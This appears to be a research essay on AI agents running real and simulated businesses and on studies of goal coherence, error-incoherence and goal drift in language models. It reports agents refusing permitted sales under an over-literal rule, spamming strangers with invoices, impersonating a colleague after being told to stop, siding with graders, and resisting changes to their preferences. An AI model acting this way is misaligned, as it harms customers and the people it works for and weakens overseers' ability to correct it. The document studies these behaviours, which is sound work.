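
Inaction is the hardest failure to classify. Claudius ignored an offer worth about $85 in profit, which looks like a lack of optimisation, because it knew about the offer and needed to make only one purchase to fill it. Muse's 40 hours of sleep might be the same fault, or Muse might have concluded that nothing it could do would earn money. That conclusion would have been reasonable, since the seven agents together earned nothing from customers. An experimenter could ask an agent to forecast its earnings before it goes to sleep, then have a customer email it an offer like Claudius's. An agent that had only been pessimistic would fill the order, whereas one that replied politely and went back to sleep would be failing to use what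 it knew.

A badly specified goal best explains why Astra read the delivery rule too literally. The rule had no stated purpose and came with no guidance on how to weigh it against a sale. Astra's training must also have made it unusually cautious about breaking instructions, because Fable worked under the same rule and made 11 sales. Andon Labs could test this by adding that the rule's purpose is to keep promises to customers and that an agent may accept any order it can deliver on time. If Astra then accepted the orders it had refused, the way the goal was worded was at fault, but if it still refused them, it was probably following a pattern of caution without assessing what the refusal would achieve.

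Harmful pursuit of profit is the clearest sign of optimisation in these deployments. Qwen 3.8 kept finding new ways to reach the same strangers each time it met an obstacle, which is close to what Soares means by wanting. Its instruction mentioned money but no limits, so a badly set goal explains the harm well, though it explains the lack of revenue less well, because hardly anyone pays a surprise invoice for $599. Qwen may have been optimising for revenue with a very bad forecast, or it may have been aiming at the number of invoices sent. Saul's campaign raises the same doubt, since paying people to buy an app improves the figures without improving the business. Bottleneck Labs could test this by subtracting a penalty from the agent's score for each complaint and cancelled invoice, and telling the agent so, because an agent that was pursuing money would then change its methods.

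Mona may have impersonated a second colleague because it had forgotten the order to stop, because it read the order as covering only the first colleague's name, or because it put getting a licence quickly ahead of obeying. Keeping the order permanently in the prompt would test the first explanation, and wording it to cover every employee would test the second.

### Small trials and better models

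The evidence for these diagnoses is thin. It includes only one shop and one café, and Bottleneck Labs ran each model once, so its results can't separate a fixed weakness from error-incoherence, which is inconsistency between runs. MMM-Bench has five businesses per model, but the models chose different businesses, and funeral programmes account for half of Fable's loss. The seventy-seven-hour trial was also too short to build repeat custom or a reputation, and it took place in the weeks before Christmas.

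People helped some agents and obstructed others. Andon Labs corrected Luna's logo, reminded it of its own policy and reviewed its decision to dismiss a worker. Claudius never had direct access to a payment system, so a person could check each purchase. But Saul lost three hours when its computer ran out of memory, and it struggled with a payment card that its makers hadn't tested properly. An honest agent that can't open an advertising account may fail for reasons that have little to do with how it makes decisions.

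The most serious gap is that nobody gave fifteen human founders $1,000 each, the same rules and the same 77 hours for comparison. Many of them would surely have lost money too, and some would have sensibly kept the cash. The first version of Vending-Bench included a human baseline, though, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, beat on average. systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend* adds that every model's results varied greatly and that some runs collapsed after the agent misunderstood the state of its business.

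Newer models generally do better than older ones, at least in simulation. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, the best model would need almost five more years to reach the estimate for a strong human strategy, though AI progress has seldom been linear. Grok 4.3 finished the simulated year with $35, while Grok 4.7, three versions later, finished with $10,537. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5, but that difference is smaller than the margin of uncertainty Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone.

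These gains are stronger evidence than the recovery of Project Vend, because the simulated task stays the same while the models change. They are weaker evidence about finding customers, because a simulated machine has passers-by from the first day, and an agent will do well if it buys cheaply and keeps the machine stocked. The fifteen real businesses had to persuade strangers to visit a website less than four days old.

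## Does greater capability make agents more consistent?

Newer agents generally do better than older ones, as the rising scores on Vending-Bench 2 show, but they still fail. One prediction is that very capable agents will pursue stable objectives, so an agent whose objective differs from its owner's will go wrong in the same direction every time. Soares's argument about long tasks supports this, and so does the money-pump argument, if training penalises inconsistency that costs money. The rival prediction is that agents will remain inconsistent on tasks they find hard, and that their failures will look more like accidents.

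Sohl-Dickstein (2023) made the second prediction, which he called the hot mess theory, pointing out that people are intelligent and often undermine themselves. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions, five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the other six ranked it by how coherently each entity behaved. The entities that seemed more intelligent to one group seemed less coherent to the other. This is weak evidence, partly because the coherence question combined whether a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour with whether the entity undermines itself. A large company, for example, has many goals but may pursue all of them skilfully.

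### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with measurements. They ran a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it ranges from 0, when every run makes the same mistake, to 1, when the mistakes cancel out on average. For a set of tasks, the researchers divided the total variance by the total error. The table gives examples for a target of 0.

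| Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Half 2, half −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Half 4, half 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Half 0.1, half −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a version of the bias–variance decomposition based on probabilities. Let *y* be the distribution that gives the right answer a probability of 1, *f* the model's distribution in one run, and *f̄* the geometric mean of its distributions over all runs, rescaled to sum to 1. Let D(*p*‖*q*) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far *q* is from *p*. The average error is then D(*y*‖*f̄*) + E[D(*f̄*‖*f*)], where E is the average over runs. The first term serves as bias² and the second as the variance.

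On programming tasks, each software test counts as 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails, and the target is 1. If the code passes a test in a share *p* of runs, the error is 1 − *p*, bias² is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence for that test is *p*. An agent that improves from passing a test 10% of the time to 90% therefore raises its error-incoherence on that test from 0.1 to 0.9. Over many tests, high error-incoherence means that the agent fails mostly on tests it often passes, so trying again would often help.

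### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on MMLU, GPQA, SWE-bench (repairing faults in real software) and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers to nearly every question. Sonnet 4 changed its answer almost every time it was asked one question about being disconnected, though the researchers chose this example because the answers varied so much.

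In general, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (their error-incoherence). Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A short argument may support only one of a question's options, while longer arguments can support several. Longer attempts would then disagree more because of the question itself. Raising the models' reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

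The effect of model size on consistency depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend for the hardest questions was noisy. Bias fell at similar rates across all question groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not on MMLU. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

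Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias didn't change. If bias² is 1 and variance is 3, for example, error-incoherence is 0.75 for single answers, 0.5 for averages of three and about 0.09 for averages of 32. A shop's agent could compare several draft orders before sending one, but it couldn't average orders it had already placed.

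Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that variance dominates error on long tasks. GPT-5's results on METR's longer software tasks suggest that this isn't universal. The model failed about a third of those tasks every time and had mixed results on only another third. If each task counts as a single pass-or-fail test, variance can account for at most about 17% of GPT-5's error on these tasks. But a pass-or-fail score can't show whether an agent that always fails a task fails the same way each time.

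### Networks that copy an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser searching for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, f(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*). Here *x* is the optimiser's position in four dimensions, *b* is the lowest point and the matrix *A* sets the bowl's shape. The bowl curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes direct descent difficult. At each step the optimiser moved a distance of 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent.

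The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each from random starting points. They trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each move from the current position, writing both as strings of digits. The networks then made 2,048 moves on their own from each of 4,096 starting points.

Larger networks predicted the optimiser's moves better, followed its path for longer and finished closer to the lowest point. The smaller networks eventually strayed from the path and stalled. Bias and variance both shrank as network size increased, but bias shrank much faster, so variance made up a growing share of the error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

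Reliability clearly lagged behind capability. Mistakes compounded, as Ross and Bagnell described. Unlike current agents, the networks had also never practised on the results of their own moves.

It is less clear that the networks had learned an objective, so the experiment is better evidence about how well networks imitate an optimiser than about whether they become one. Each network saw only its current position, and all its training came from one bowl. If the researchers had moved the lowest point, the network would have kept heading for the old one, because nothing in its input would have changed, so it would fail the can-ordering test. Low bias is also weak evidence of a learned objective, because the measure pools end points from many starting points. If those starting points were spread evenly around the lowest point, a network that never moved would have a bias of zero.

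### Objections and replies

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that a share of error doesn't measure its size. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and it questions why high error-incoherence should reassure anyone that such a model won't pursue harmful goals. One of the paper's authors replied that this would be a much better position, because any unwanted goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. That is a fair answer for harms that require long, coordinated effort, but it is less reassuring if a single mistake is enough, such as one payment that empties the shop's bank account.

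The authors accepted part of the criticism. One said the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. They revised their blog post to clarify that they measured only the make-up of the error, not how often models fail or how consistent their successful attempts are.

The post also objects that a consistent mistake may come from lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. On Vending-Bench 2, for example, GPT-6 Astra finished about $47,500 short of the estimate for a strong human strategy. Even if its final balances had a standard deviation of $10,000, variance would make up only about 4% of its squared error, and bias would make up the rest. That bias wouldn't mean Astra was trying to earn less.

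A commenter objected that inconsistent answers can serve a consistent goal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random. If a shop always cuts its prices on Fridays, customers learn to wait until Friday, so an agent that wants profit might vary the day. This objection has little force against the multiple-choice results, because each question has one right answer, or against the SWE-bench results, because two different programs that pass the same tests count as the same result. It matters more for the open-ended questions, where the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and for most decisions in running a shop.

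The effect of model size is also disputed. According to the post, consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. The author who replied pointed out that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. But those two were the survey and the imitated optimiser, and neither is strong evidence about agents trained on results. The author's more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, is easier to defend.

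Critics also pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build agents that can reliably pursue long tasks. The author answered that this work reduces total error but doesn't specifically target its split between bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues do expect one kind of bias to become more important as models improve: the gap between what developers reward and what they intend. They believed their own tasks had little of this bias, so their results don't conflict with the finding that later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader.

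The tested models were current in summer 2025 and are now well behind the best. Comparing sizes of Qwen3 is also an imperfect way to study capability, because the models of late 2026 differ from those of 2025 in training as well as size.

### Do larger models have more stable preferences?

The best-known evidence for growing coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which the model preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and collected repeated answers. They then assumed that the value a model places on an outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ². If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

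P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

For example, if the mean for *x* is one unit higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

This description fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they valued most just over 60% of the time. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed.

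These results don't contradict those of Hägele and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers and treated the remaining disagreement as noise, so a model can have a coherent ranking on average and still answer differently from one run to the next. A coherent ranking of outcomes also doesn't show that an agent will keep acting on it for weeks.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that the disagreement is noise. If a model has one ranking plus noise, and prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. The study finds systematic violations of this rule, even when the wording and order of the options stay the same. A mixture of rankings could produce such violations. Suppose an agent uses these three rankings equally often:

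- cola, lemonade, iced tea
- lemonade, iced tea, cola
- iced tea, cola, lemonade

Each ranking is coherent. Over many choices, though, the agent picks cola over lemonade, lemonade over iced tea, and iced tea over cola, each two-thirds of the time. This is the cycle that the wholesaler exploited. An agent like this would have several stable objectives and switch between them.

Context may affect which ranking a model uses. Mazeika and colleagues' results held across translation into seven languages and changes of phrasing, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the deployment setting changes a model's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large inconsistencies when six models assigned numbers to preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. But those models were estimating what a person wanted, so the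 result is weaker evidence about their own preferences.

Size seems to matter less among recent models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a single ranking per model predicted choices about as well for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, as for the other six.

### Keeping an assigned goal

Another way to test consistency is to give an agent a goal and see whether it keeps to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to pursue a goal, such as maximising profit, and used emails and news articles to pressure it towards a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. They measured goal drift as the drop in the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal, compared with its share without the pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% would be a drift of 0.2.

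All four models drifted. When the instructions simply told them to maximise profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that profit was their only goal reduced drift considerably. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift also seemed to increase as the models' history grew longer and they became more likely to continue patterns in it.

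In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 simulated quarters, while the older GPT-4o-mini still did. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift when they did not reason first. Reasoning helped, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

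In another version, the agent had to cut emissions for a time and then switch to pursuing profit. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recognised the new goal and spent new money accordingly, but many kept the old shares even though their instructions required them to use the whole budget. This looks like another knowing-doing gap. When the first phase lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters.

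These handovers are more informative than the runs without drift, because an agent that has pursued profit for 29 quarters can pursue it in the thirtieth by copying its own record. GPT-5.1 abandoned the pattern in its prompt when that pattern conflicted with its goal, which is better evidence that the goal was guiding its choices. The evidence is limited to simulations with a clear goal and at most a few dozen steps. In a smaller trial in a simulated emergency room, the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

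### Repeating the same task

The newest broad comparison covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times on 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over two years of releases, but consistency between runs improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

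The score for consistent results is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, as does one that passes all five, but an agent that passes three scores 0.04. A model's consistency score can therefore fall when it starts to solve tasks it used to fail every time. This may explain part of the small models' advantage. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs also vary more because these models can solve a task in more ways.

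Variation between runs, whatever its cause, is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent. But it is poor evidence about whether the agent has a stable objective, because two runs can pursue the same goal in different ways and only one may succeed.

### Measurements on current agents

Deciding between the two predictions would require running current agents, such as those based on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, many times on the same long tasks. A simulated shop would suit this because it can restart from the same position. Thirty runs per model would give a much better estimate of variance than the five or six that Andon Labs used for its Vending-Bench 2 averages. Researchers should compare models of different capability on the same tasks and lengths, and report bias and variance in absolute terms as well as the share.

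| Measurement | If capable agents have stable objectives | If they remain inconsistent on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the simulation from a month to a year | Losses between runs remain similar | Losses vary more and more between runs |
| Infer an objective from half the runs and use it to predict the rest | It predicts the agent's mistakes | It predicts the successes but few of the mistakes |
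| Change the payoffs halfway through | Nearly all runs change in the same direction | Some runs change and others continue as before |
| Give the agent a history in which another agent has drifted | It returns to its objective | It often continues the drift |

Differences between runs should count as errors only if they lead to worse results. If one run discounts cola on Tuesday and another on Thursday, and both earn the same profit, the agent may be pursuing profit consistently. The researchers would also have to distinguish a wrong objective from a lack of skill, since both can produce the same mistake every time. If an agent overpays for cans in all 30 runs, the researchers could show it the supplier's true costs and the lowest price that other buyers had obtained. The agent should then pay less if it had only negotiated badly, but would probably go on overpaying if it was trying to please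 the supplier.
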